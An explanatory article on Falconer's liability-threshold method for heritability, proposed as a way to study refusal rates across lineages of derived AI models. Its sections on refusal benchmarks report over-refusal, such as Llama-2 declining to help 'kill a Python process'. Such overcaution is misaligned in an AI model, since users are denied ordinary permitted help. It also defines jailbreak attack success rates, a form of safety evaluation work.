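# Liability-threshold models for refusal and other yes-or-no behaviors in derived AI models

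## All-or-none traits, refusal rates and derived models

A liability-threshold model is a statistical model of a trait that an individual either has or lacks. It assumes that each individual has some level of a continuous quantity, the liability, which is not observed directly, and that the trait appears in every individual whose liability exceeds a threshold. Geneticists developed the idea for diseases and malformations that run in families but do not follow the simple ratios of single-gene inheritance. The best-known form comes from D. S. Falconer, who in 1965 published a way to estimate the heritability of a disease from how often it occurs among patients' relatives.

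Large language models have yes-or-no behaviors too. A model asked for help with something harmful either answers or refuses, and developers report how often it refuses as a percentage. Developers also make many new models by modifying older ones, so models have parents, siblings and more distant relatives. The geneticists' method might therefore work for models, but no published study appears to have applied Falconer's estimator to refusal in a family of models, so this remains an open question. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on other questions.

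### A disease and its hidden scale

Infantile pyloric stenosis is a narrowing of the stomach's outlet that keeps milk from passing. Each baby is recorded as either having it or not. In *Familial aggregation and heritability of pyloric stenosis*, Krogh and colleagues (2010) followed 1,999,738 children born in Denmark between 1977 and 2008 through their first year. Surgeons operated on 3,362 of them for the condition, an incidence (the share of a population that shows a trait) of about 1.7 per thousand.

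Identical twins of an affected child had the condition at 182 times the ordinary rate. The figure was 29 times for fraternal twins, 18.5 times for full siblings, 5 times for half-siblings and 3 times for cousins. *Common Birth Defect Likely Inherited*, from the medical news service HealthDay, reports that 46% of children with an affected identical twin had the condition, compared with 7.7% of those with an affected fraternal twin.

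Identical twins inherit the same genes, so if genes alone determined the trait, the figure would be near 100% rather than 46%. A single gene also fits the pattern poorly. Half-siblings share half as much inherited DNA as full siblings, so a rare dominant gene would make their extra risk roughly half as large. It was actually less than a quarter as large, though the half-sibling estimate is rough (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.7).

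The threshold model handles both facts by supposing that many influences add up. In Falconer's version, which *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction* sets out, an individual's liability L is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part:

L = G + E

Disease occurs when liability, L, exceeds the threshold. Geneticists usually assume that liability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck* gives the standard justification that a sum of many separate influences tends toward a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each one. This remains an assumption because liability isn't observed directly.

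Liability has no natural unit, so geneticists set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The threshold then depends only on the incidence, K. It is Φ⁻¹(1 − K), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. This is the formula in *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting disease risk in embryos. For the Danish incidence, the threshold is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Two babies with liabilities of 2.8 and −1 are far apart on the liability scale, but both are healthy, so they are identical on the observed scale, which consists of 0s and 1s and the percentages that summarize them.

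Thresholds can differ between groups. Pyloric stenosis affects five times as many boys as girls, and according to *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases* it is the best-known case in which geneticists have proposed a separate threshold for each sex. But the lower incidence in girls could also come from a lower average liability with the same threshold, and we cannot tell from incidence alone which explanation is right.

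With liability in hand, heritability has a simple definition. Variance measures how much individuals differ (it is the average squared distance from the mean), and heritability is the share of the variance that goes with inherited differences:

h² = Var(G) / Var(L)

Krogh and colleagues put the heritability of pyloric stenosis at 87%. This figure describes Danish children as a group and does not mean that genes are 87% responsible for any one baby's illness. It also depends on the children's environments. If every baby grew up under identical conditions, Var(E) would shrink and heritability would rise without any change in genes.

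*Mapping the heritability of disease* (Auning, Trabjerg and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Danish health registers covering more than 10 million people and over a thousand health outcomes. Its twin estimates of heritability averaged 0.445 on the liability scale, ranging from 0.256 for infectious diseases to 0.764 for endocrine and metabolic diseases.

### How refusal becomes a percentage

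A refusal is a response in which a model declines to do what the user asked. To measure refusals, researchers assemble a benchmark, a fixed list of requests sorted into harmful and harmless. They give the model every request, and a judge, often a second language model, labels each response. The rate for each label is the fraction of requests whose responses received it.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this for 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Across four benchmarks they collected more than 7.1 million responses. Their judge sorted each one as a refusal, a safe compliance or an unsafe compliance, and from these labels they computed two rates:

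- Over-refusal rate: the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
- Harmful compliance rate: the share of harmful requests to which the model responds with unsafe content.

A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it, for instance by correcting its premise. Such a response counts as neither a refusal nor harmful compliance, so the harmful compliance rate can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate on harmful requests.

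*XSTest* (2023) is a benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. It contains 250 safe requests, many built around alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones that differ from the safe ones by a small edit. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) is paired with "kill a person." In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama-2 refused the Python request on the ground that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process." According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), over-refusal can arise when training that increases refusal of harmful requests also increases refusal of requests that only resemble them.

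Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). If models differed only in how readily they refuse, high over-refusal would go with low harmful compliance. On a benchmark called OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B roughly fits that pattern, refusing 0.26% of harmless requests and complying unsafely with 29.71% of harmful ones. But Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. The correlation is a crude measure here because many of the rates are at or near zero, but Airavata and Qwen are enough to show that describing a model takes at least two numbers, and that a liability to refuse must be defined for a particular kind of request.

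A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge decides produced a harmful answer. Under the criteria of *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, an answer that does the harmful thing counts as a success even if it includes warnings, but one that only discusses the harmful thing does not. Other benchmarks use different criteria, and as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, some percentages are the share of individual answers that succeed, while others are the share of requests that succeed at least once in several attempts.

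### Models made from other models

New models are usually made from existing ones. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, and a variant that uses less compute trains only a small add-on called an adapter. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. A derived model is one made by any of these methods, and a lineage is a base model and all the models derived from it, directly or through several steps.

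In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped these relations on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, which then held 1.86 million. They also counted quantizations, copies that store the same parameters at lower precision. In one modest tree, the base model, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 18 direct offspring, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own, yet the tree grew to 147 models over five generations. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The map includes only relations that uploaders logged, so it omits any model whose maker did not name a parent.

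*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them. New derived models have also become concentrated in one family. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), the share of new fine-tunes and adaptations that start from Qwen, a family of Chinese models, rises from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Merges are rarer than fine-tunes on Hugging Face as a whole, but *Model Merging* (2026) puts them at roughly 30% of the models on the site's Open LLM leaderboard. A merged model has two or more parents, so a lineage that contains merges is no longer a simple tree.

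Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. They also found that siblings resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. They attribute this to developers repeatedly changing models in the same direction. Resemblance between relatives is therefore not enough to show inheritance, since siblings may be alike because of what developers did to both of them. The study looked at descriptive traits, such as license, language and task, and did not measure behavior.

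Al Hasan and Biswas report that refusal rates vary less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. They use "family" to mean a developer's successive releases, which need not descend from one another. With so few releases, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), so it is only weak evidence that models in the same family have similar refusal rates.

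### One probit

The difference between a model's refusal rates before and after fine-tuning can understate how much its inclination to refuse harmful requests has changed, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, its refusal rate has little room to rise, and even a substantial drop in its inclination to refuse may barely lower the rate. This compression of real differences is called a ceiling effect near 100% and a floor effect near 0%.

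Two transformations stretch the ends of the scale back out. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard normal distribution below which that percentage of the distribution lies, so 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% a probit of 1 and 97.7% a probit of 2. The log-odds, or logit, of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is also 0 at 50%, and its curve has nearly the same shape as the probit's. The liability model uses the probit. If an AI model's liability to refuse is normally distributed across harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 1, then the probit of its refusal rate is the amount by which its average liability exceeds the threshold.

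Now let three models each lose exactly one probit:

| Refusal before | Refusal after | Percentage points lost | Requests not refused, per 1,000 | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 | from 1 to 18 | 2.9 |
| 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 | from 23 to 159 | 2.1 |
| 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 | from 159 to 500 | 1.7 |

These three changes are the same size on the liability scale, because the whole bell curve shifts down by one standard deviation in each. The loss in percentage points is twenty times as large in the last row as in the first, but the rate at which the model fails to refuse rises 18-fold in the first row and threefold in the last. The results differ only because the threshold cuts the first curve far out in its thin tail and the last one near its thick middle.

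If the liability model is right, the first model's percentage fell less than the third's only because it started further from the threshold, so the smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust. This could be tested, since a second dose of the same fine-tuning should take the first model from 98.2% to about 86%. The last column of the table gives some reason for caution, because the three losses are equal in probits but not in log-odds. The two scales agree closely in the middle of the range but diverge in the tails. The claim that the three models underwent the same change therefore depends partly on assuming that liability is normally distributed, especially near 100%, where much of the interest lies.

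Published rates do fall in that region. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmless response. Safe redirection counts as harmless, so this is not a pure refusal rate. For Fable 5.1 the share was 94.67% with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which supplies one. Anthropic reports only percentages, but on the probit scale this gain of 4.9 points is almost exactly one probit. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 also scored 1.7 points lower than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. That difference is less than a fifth of a probit, whereas the 1.7-point difference in the first row of the table is a full probit.

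Over-refusal rates in the same document range from 0% to 1.54%. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with one. This difference can't be measured in probits because the probit of 0% is minus infinity.

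## Falconer's method for estimating heritability from incidence

The probit converts a percentage into a position on a hidden scale. Falconer's method estimates how strongly liability to a disease runs in families from two percentages, the incidence of the disease in a population and its incidence among the relatives of people who have it. The idea of a hidden normal scale behind yes-or-no records was already more than sixty years old when Falconer introduced the method.

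### Pearson's tables and Wright's guinea pigs

Around 1900 the English statistician Karl Pearson wanted to measure how closely two traits go together when the records give only two categories for each, such as treated or untreated and recovered or died. He assumed that each pair of categories comes from dividing a hidden, normally distributed quantity at some point, and asked what correlation between the two hidden quantities would produce the observed counts. This is now called the tetrachoric correlation. Joakim Ekström reproduces one of Pearson's examples, the records of 928 diphtheria patients. Of the 462 who received antitoxin, 319 recovered, compared with 177 of the 466 who did not. If each category is coded as 0 or 1, the ordinary correlation, known as phi, is 0.3, while the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5.

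The two measures differ because phi depends on where the cuts fall as well as on how closely the hidden quantities are related. A hidden correlation of 0.5 gives a phi of 0.33 if half the population lies beyond each cut, but only 0.12 if 1% does. In *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* (1912), Pearson complained that some recent writers had treated the two measures as equal or proportional.

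We cannot tell from the four counts behind a tetrachoric correlation whether the hidden quantities are normally distributed, or whether they exist. Pearson illustrated this with an invented table of 1,000 mothers, of whom 750 had jobs both before and after giving birth and 250 had none at either time. If employment is a normally distributed quantity cut in two, the correlation must be exactly 1. But when Pearson divided the jobs by kind, 128 of the 668 factory workers had moved to other work after the birth, so the perfect correlation came from using coarse categories.

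Pearson also used hidden scales for inherited traits. In *On the Theory of Contingency*, he recalls arranging eye colors and the coat colors of horses in order and then deducing a scale for them. According to the review *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, Sewall Wright brought the threshold into genetics in 1934 to explain why some guinea pigs have extra toes. Wright worked with inbred strains, whose members are nearly identical genetically. Extra toes were more common in some strains than in others, but even within a strain some animals had them and some didn't. Wright proposed that a strain's genes predispose it to the trait to some degree, and that environmental differences, such as an animal's position in the uterus and its blood supply before birth, decide which individuals develop it. He also allowed some role for chance.

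Several geneticists worked on threshold models over the next three decades, and in 1961 C. O. Carter proposed one for pyloric stenosis. Falconer contributed a way to estimate heritability from ordinary family records.

### From two incidences to a heritability

Doctors in the 1960s knew that many diseases were more common among patients' relatives than in the general population. But Falconer (1965) pointed out in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases* that the size of this increase does not directly tell us how strong the hereditary factor is. Falconer preferred "liability" to "susceptibility" because the hidden quantity has to include outside circumstances. For an infectious disease, it covers both a person's immune defenses and their exposure to the infection.

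Suppose that a disease affects 1% of a population and 5% of the parents, siblings and children of people who have it (their first-degree relatives). If liability has a normal distribution, the 1% incidence puts the threshold t at 2.326 standard deviations above the population's mean. The 5% incidence puts the same threshold at only t_R = 1.645 standard deviations above the relatives' mean. The threshold hasn't moved, so the relatives' mean must be higher than the population's by

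t − t_R = 2.326 − 1.645 = 0.681

Falconer saw the normality of liability as a choice of scale rather than a claim about biology, since one can stretch the scale of any continuous quantity until its distribution is normal. He excluded diseases in which a single gene with a large effect splits the population into separate clumps, because stretching the scale doesn't work for them. The method also makes an empirical assumption that the liabilities of two relatives have a joint normal distribution, with the same straight-line relationship between them at every level. As Curnow and Smith (1975) make explicit in *Multifactorial Models for Familial Diseases in Man*, stretching the scale can make liability normal in the population but cannot guarantee joint normality between relatives.

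The subtraction also requires liability to have the same variance among the relatives as in the population. Otherwise 2.326 and 1.645 are in different units. If the relatives had the population's mean but a standard deviation 41% larger, 5% of them would still be affected, and we couldn't distinguish that case from a mean shift of 0.681 using the two incidences alone.

Next we need to know how far above average the affected people themselves are. Their mean liability, i, is the average of the part of the curve beyond the threshold:

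i = (1/K) ∫ x φ(x) dx, taken from t upward

Here K is the population incidence and φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. The slope of the curve at any point is −xφ(x), so the integral is simply the curve's height at the threshold, which geneticists write as z. Therefore

i = z/K = 0.02665/0.01 = 2.665

The average affected person is only about a third of a standard deviation past the threshold, because the curve falls steeply there.

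Dividing the relatives' shift by the patients' gives the regression of relatives on patients:

b = (t − t_R)/i = 0.681/2.665 = 0.256

For each standard deviation by which patients exceed the population mean, their relatives exceed it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Falconer compared this to a breeding experiment, which involves selecting animals well above the herd's average and measuring how much of their advantage appears in their offspring. If the variances are equal, b is also the correlation in liability between relatives.

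The last step is to divide by the coefficient of relationship, r, which is 1/2 for first-degree relatives, 1/4 for uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces, and 1/8 for first cousins. If relatives resemble each other only through genes whose effects add up, the expected regression is r times the heritability, so

h² = b/r = 0.256/0.5 = 0.51

This heritability is the share of variance due to the additive effects of genes. It excludes dominance (interaction between the two copies of a gene) and interactions between different genes. Full siblings can share some of these non-additive effects, so estimates from siblings tend to be slightly high.

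The more serious assumption in the last step is that relatives do not share an environment that affects the disease. Families share food, habits and infections, and Falconer accepted that these could account for some or even all of the regression. Curnow and Smith thought any family study should first deal with this problem, and complained that researchers very often ignored it. Adoption studies are one way to deal with it. In one that they describe, 13 of 150 biological relatives of adopted people with schizophrenia had the condition (8.7%), compared with 2 of 74 adoptive relatives (2.7%). For adopted people without schizophrenia, the rates were 1.9% among biological relatives and 3.6% among adoptive relatives. The counts are small, but the excess is among relatives who shared genes with an affected person. In a lineage of AI models, Falconer's formula would include the effects of shared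 safety training in its estimate of heritability.

Two incidences are easy to misread without this calculation. Falconer gave three cases in which heritability is 50% throughout:

| Incidence in population | Incidence in first-degree relatives | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 |

Comparing a disease's incidence in patients' relatives with its incidence in the population makes heredity look most important for the rarest disease if we use the ratio, but for the most common one if we use the difference. In the lecture *Heritability of diseases*, Yengo asks students to compare a disease that affects 1% of people and 10% of patients' first-degree relatives with one that affects 15% and 30%. Falconer's formula gives heritabilities of about 78% and 66%, a much smaller gap than the tenfold and twofold ratios suggest.

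The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many affected relatives turn up. With an exactly known population incidence, the sampling variance of b is

Var(b) = (1 − K_R)/(i² × i_R² × A)

where K_R is the incidence among the relatives, i_R is the value of i that corresponds to it, and A is the number of affected relatives. In the worked case, 5 affected people among 100 relatives would give a heritability of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.16. With 50 among 1,000, the standard error would be 0.05.

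### Kidney stones, pyloric stenosis, club-foot and ulcers

Falconer tried the method on four diseases, using data others had published. For kidney stones, 36 of 1,437 first-degree relatives of patients had the disease (2.5%), compared with 6 of 1,473 relatives of healthy people matched to the patients for age and sex (0.4%). Relatives of healthy people are slightly healthier than the general population, so Falconer multiplied b by 0.996 to correct for the difference. The estimated heritability was 46%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. About 70% of the sampling variance came from the comparison group, which had only six cases.

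Pyloric stenosis was a harder test because its incidence differs between the sexes. In Carter's data it affected 0.5% of boys and 0.1% of girls, yet it was more common among the relatives of affected girls than among those of affected boys. Carter had explained this with a threshold. Falconer kept the threshold fixed and gave girls a lower mean liability. An affected girl is therefore further above the average for her sex than an affected boy is above his, and her relatives are also further above the averages for their own sex. When patient and relative differ in sex, t is calculated for the relatives' sex and i for the patients'. For male relatives of affected girls, this gives b = (2.576 − 0.951)/3.367 = 0.483.

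| Affected child | Relatives | Incidence in relatives | Heritability ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Male | 5.03% (16 of 318) | 64 ± 8% |
| Boy | Female | 2.15% (7 of 326) | 74 ± 11% |
| Girl | Male | 17.07% (14 of 82) | 97 ± 10% |
| Girl | Female | 6.58% (5 of 76) | 94 ± 13% |

The incidences in relatives differ eightfold, but the heritabilities differ by a factor of only 1.5. Falconer considered the four estimates reasonably consistent and combined them into a single estimate of 79 ± 5%. Calling them consistent seems a bit generous, because the lowest and highest are about two and a half standard errors apart, and both estimates from affected girls are higher than both from affected boys. Still, the combined figure is not far from the 87% that Krogh and colleagues later found.

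In the club-foot data, none of the 187 female relatives of affected boys had the condition, so their incidence had no finite probit. Falconer left this group out and got a heritability of 70 ± 8% from the other three, noting that the omission biased the result upward. Falconer also calculated that the group's true incidence could be as high as 1.96% and still plausibly produce no cases. That incidence would correspond to a heritability of 68%, so this group's result did not contradict the others, but it provided very little other information about heritability.

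Age complicated the estimate for peptic ulcer, because the incidence among men rose from 0.8% at about age 20 to 7.35% at about 50, and patients' siblings were older on average than the general population. Falconer therefore compared the siblings with a population incidence adjusted to their ages, and estimated heritability at 37 ± 6%. This is an average over two diseases, since stomach and duodenal ulcers run in families separately.

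Falconer found it encouraging that peptic ulcer had the lowest heritability estimate of the four diseases. A shared environment seems most likely to matter for this disease, and it would have pushed the estimate up. The argument is suggestive at best, because Falconer didn't have enough data to check for this bias by comparing different kinds of relatives.

Once heritability has been estimated, the formula can be used in reverse to predict an incidence that nobody has measured. Falconer imagined a woman whose sister had a son with club-foot. Her own child would be that boy's first cousin, so b should be 0.70 × 1/8 = 0.0875. If the child is a boy, the distance to the threshold falls from 2.944 to 2.661, and his risk is 0.39%, or about 1 in 250, compared with about 0.16% for boys in general.

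High heritability implies that the ordinary differences in environment within the population account for little of the variation. A new treatment is not among those differences, so it could still work. Likewise, we could not use a high heritability of refusal across existing fine-tunes to predict how well a new kind of fine-tuning could remove refusal.

### Corrections for twins and other relatives

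Two years later Falconer (1967), in *The inheritance of liability to diseases with variable age of onset*, acknowledged an error that J. H. Edwards had noticed. Affected people are the upper tail of a normal distribution of liability, so most of them are just past the threshold and a few are far beyond it. If liability is partly inherited, their relatives' liabilities can't be exactly normally distributed. Falconer thought this made little difference for ordinary relatives, because when animals are bred from the top of a normal distribution, their offspring's distribution still looks normal.

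For identical twins, however, the error was serious. Suppose that a disease with 1% incidence has a heritability of 100%. Identical twins then have identical liabilities, so every identical twin of an affected person must also be affected. But the formula puts the average liability of these twins at 2.665, which is 0.34 above the threshold. If their liabilities had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, only about 63% of them would be affected. The method therefore gives a heritability of 100% for a concordance (the share of patients' twins who are also affected) of about 65%, which is too high.

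*Heritability of liability and concordance in monozygous twins* (Smith, 1970) explains that there are two separate biases, because the relatives' distribution is both skewed and narrower than the population's. Edwards had avoided both in 1969 by returning to the tetrachoric correlation. This method uses all pairs of relatives in the population, rather than only the relatives of affected people, because the liabilities of all pairs have a joint normal distribution if the model is right. In the worked case, both members are affected in 1% × 5% = 0.05% of pairs, so the estimate is the correlation that puts both members beyond the threshold in that share of pairs.

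Smith reached the same results with a different method. He divided the population into 40 classes by genetic liability, computed how many people in each class would be affected and how many of their relatives would be, and added up the classes. Both methods showed that Falconer's formula gives estimates about one-tenth too low for most relatives. It overestimates only when the correlation is above about 0.9, which in practice happens only with identical twins and a highly heritable disease.

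Smith's calculation also showed that twin concordance can be low even when heritability is high. For a disease with 1% incidence and no shared environment, only about 13% of affected people's identical twins should have it if heritability is 50%, and about 37% if it is 80%. An old study of club-foot had found a concordance of 33% in identical twins. This seemed too low for the heritabilities of 60% to 68% estimated from other relatives, but Smith calculated that it implied a heritability of about 83%, so the twins were more alike than those estimates predicted.

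Reich, James and Morris published a formula in 1972 that keeps Falconer's approach but corrects the variance. Yengo's lecture derives it. Among affected people, the variance of liability is 1 − k, where

k = i(i − t)

For a 1% incidence, k is 2.665 × 0.339 = 0.90, so affected people have only about a tenth of the population's variance. Their relatives inherit part of this narrowing. If the correlation between relatives is ρ, the relatives' variance is 1 − kρ², and the equation for their shift becomes

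ρi = t − t_R √(1 − kρ²)

The unknown ρ is on both sides of the equation, but squaring gives a quadratic. For incidences of 1% in the population and 5% in relatives, the solution is ρ = 0.278. The relatives' standard deviation is then 0.965 instead of 1, so their mean is 1.587 below the threshold rather than 1.645, and 0.74 above the population mean rather than 0.68. Doubling ρ gives a heritability of 0.56, compared with Falconer's 0.51.

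This also explains why the bias changes direction for twins. When the relatives' mean is below the threshold, a narrower curve puts fewer of them beyond it, so the mean must be higher than Falconer's formula gives to produce the observed incidence. When more than half of the relatives are affected, their mean is above the threshold and the effect reverses. The 46% concordance for pyloric stenosis in identical twins is just below the 50% point where this happens. With the Danish incidence, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89.

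Reich and colleagues corrected the variance but still treated the relatives' distribution as normal. Curnow (1972), in *The Multifactorial Model for the Inheritance of Liability to Disease*, removed that approximation by reducing the joint normal calculation to a single integral that a computer could evaluate easily. For a disease with 1% incidence, Curnow's tables give first-degree relatives 3.39 times the ordinary risk if the correlation is 0.2 and 5.56 times if it is 0.3. The worked case has five times the risk, which puts its correlation at roughly 0.28, so the remaining skew hardly matters here.

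Falconer's 1967 paper also relaxed the equal-variance condition. The original method required liability to vary equally in all the groups under comparison, including boys and girls. Charles Smith pointed out that the formula already allows for a difference between the sexes, because it measures the patients' deviation in units of their own sex's standard deviation and the relatives' in units of theirs. What it then estimates is

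b = r × h₁ × h₂ × r_G

where h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities in the two groups, and r_G is the genetic correlation, which is 1 if the same genes affect liability in both. Relatives must still vary as much as the general population of their own sex, apart from the narrowing that Reich and colleagues corrected.

None of these repairs deals with shared environment or a wrong model. Curnow and Smith list correlations in liability for schizophrenia of 0.39 between siblings and 0.28 between second-degree relatives. Dividing by relatedness gives heritabilities of 78% and 112%, and the second is impossible. They name several possible reasons for such a result, including genetic interactions, family effects that were not removed, and a disease that does not fit the model.

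The model does not, however, depend on a sharp threshold, which biologists found implausible because a tiny difference in liability would separate the sick from the healthy. Smith and Curnow both showed that the model is mathematically the same as one in which each person's inherited liability sets a probability of disease that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The randomness comes from the environmental part of liability. For instance, with a heritability of 51% and an incidence of 1%, someone whose inherited liability is above average by 2 standard deviations of the population's total liability has about a 32% chance of the disease.

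## How heritability changes between percentages and liability

Falconer's method estimates heritability on the liability scale. A researcher could instead code each person as 0 or 1 and estimate heritability directly from those numbers, as breeders do from body weights. This estimate is smaller, by an amount that depends on how common the trait is. So if two sets of AI models refuse at different rates, the heritability of refusal could differ between them on the 0-or-1 scale even if it is the same on the liability scale.

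### The Dempster-Lerner formula

Dempster and Lerner published the relation between the two scales in 1950. According to *Quantitative genetics of binary disease traits* (Wray and Visscher, 2015), Alan Robertson wrote the appendix containing the mathematics, having worked with Lerner on poultry survival, another yes-or-no trait.

Let Y be 1 for a person who has the disease and 0 for a person who doesn't. If the incidence is K, the variance of Y is K(1 − K). Now raise everyone's liability by a tiny amount δ. The only people whose records change are those who were less than δ below the threshold. They make up a share zδ of the population, where z is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. On average, then, one unit of inherited liability is worth z units of Y. Multiplying a quantity by z multiplies its variance by z², so a genetic variance of h² on the liability scale becomes z²h²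 on the observed scale. Dividing by the total variance gives

h²(observed) = h²(liability) × z² / (K(1 − K))

For a liability heritability of 0.5 and no shared environment, the results are:

| Incidence | z²/(K(1 − K)) | Observed heritability | Correlation between identical twins' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.637 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.342 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.224 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.072 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

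Even at 50% incidence, heritability on the yes-or-no scale is more than a third lower than on the liability scale, because a yes-or-no record shows which side of the threshold an individual is on but not how far away. The formula is symmetrical, so a behavior that 99% of models show loses the same share of its heritability as one that 1% show.

Identical twins share all genetic effects, so the last column is the total genetic share of the variance on the observed scale. It is larger than the observed heritability, which includes only additive effects. The gap is small at a prevalence of 50%, but at 1% prevalence, about 70% of the genetic variance is non-additive. A small increase in liability raises the risk of disease much more for someone just under the threshold than for someone far below it, so the effect of one gene on that risk depends on the person's other genes. Geneticists call this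 epistasis. Here the threshold alone creates it, since the effects of the same genes add up on the liability scale. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, give this as a reason to prefer the liability scale.

Close relatives share some of these non-additive effects, so using the formula in reverse can give badly wrong estimates. In the earlier example, a disease affects 1% of a population and 5% of patients' first-degree relatives. The correlation between relatives' records is (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.040. Doubling it gives an observed heritability of 0.081, and dividing by 0.072 gives a liability heritability of 1.13, which is impossible. Falconer's formula gives 0.51 from the same two percentages, and the version with corrected variance gives 0.56.

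*Estimating disease heritability from complex pedigrees allowing for ascertainment and covariates* (Speed and Evans, 2023) found the same failure in simulated families. For diseases with 1% incidence and a true heritability of 0.5 or 0.8, estimating heritability on the observed scale and then converting it to the liability scale gave, on average, more than twice the true value. Estimates from the tetrachoric correlation, which is calculated on the liability scale from the start, had no such bias. The conversion works well when relatives' liabilities are only weakly correlated or when the incidence is near 50%. According to Wray and Visscher, livestock breeders could often rely on it because they had large families of half-siblings and studied more common traits.

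The two scales also give different predictions. Suppose that both parents have a disease with 1% incidence and a liability heritability of 0.5. The parents' average liability is 2.665, so their children's should average half of that, which puts about 15% of the children beyond the threshold. The straight-line prediction from the observed heritability of 0.036 is only 4.6% (1% + 0.036 × 99%). If the liability model is right, this is too low by a factor of about three. In other cases the straight-line prediction can be too high, depending on the heritability, the incidence and how strongly breeders select.

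### Samples with extra cases

Researchers who study a rare disease usually recruit about as many patients as healthy people, so P, the share of cases in the sample, is far above K, the incidence in the population. Lee and colleagues extended the Dempster-Lerner formula to such samples in 2011.

Their result has a fairly simple explanation if genetic effects are small. Recruiting extra patients multiplies everyone's odds of being a case by the same factor. A small difference in risk around K then becomes a difference P(1 − P)/(K(1 − K)) times as large in the sample. The slope z grows by this factor, and the variance of the records is now P(1 − P), so

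h²(observed in sample) = h²(liability) × z² P(1 − P) / (K(1 − K))²

If P equals K, this is the original formula. With K at 1% and P at 50%, a liability heritability of 0.5 appears as 0.91, compared with 0.04 in a random sample. Any liability heritability above about 0.55 would appear as more than 1. Wray and Visscher explain that oversampling patients makes the genetic variance much larger in the sample than in the population. They add that the formula is an approximation and can be biased when the oversampling is extreme and the heritability is high. It usually works in DNA studies because the genetic variants they measure tend to account for less than half of the variance in liability.

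The correction requires an incidence from outside the sample, which may be hard to get. The volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, are probably healthier than the general population. When Speed and Evans assumed that diseases were twice as common in the population as in the sample, their heritability estimates rose by 11% on average. *Liability-scale heritability estimation for biobank studies of low-prevalence disease* proposes a formula for rare diseases that is less sensitive to errors in the incidence. Researchers can also apply the conversion incorrectly when they combine many studies. Grotzinger, de la Fuente and colleagues found in *Pervasive Downward Bias in Estimates of Liability-Scale Heritability* that the standard practice makes estimates too low.

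A collection of AI models would need the same correction if someone assembled it by searching for models that had lost their refusals. K in the formula would be the share of such models among all derived models, which no one could estimate from that collection alone.

### The threshold model as a regression

Researchers now often analyze yes-or-no traits with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression. The model adds fixed effects, such as an animal's sex, to random effects, such as its inherited tendency, which it treats as draws from a normal distribution. The sum is a position on the latent scale, and a link function relates it to a probability. *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* (de Villemereuil, Schielzeth and colleagues, 2016) shows that a mixed model with a probit link is exactly the threshold model, with slightly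 different definitions of the scales.

To see why, write liability as

L = m + a + e

where m is the mean, a is the inherited part and e is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let the trait appear when L is above 0. For an individual with a known value of m + a, the probability that the noise carries L over the threshold is Φ(m + a). This is the equation of a probit regression. The latent scale measures m + a, and the liability scale measures m + a + e. If V_A is the variance of a and V_R is the variance of any other random effects, the two heritabilities are

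latent: V_A / (V_A + V_R)

liability: V_A / (V_A + V_R + 1)

With V_A = 1 and no other random effects, the same fitted model has a heritability of 100% on the latent scale and 50% on the liability scale. A heritability from a mixed model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the scale. The Dempster-Lerner formula is exact for the probit link but does not apply to the logit link, where the noise has a slightly different shape and a variance of about 3.29.

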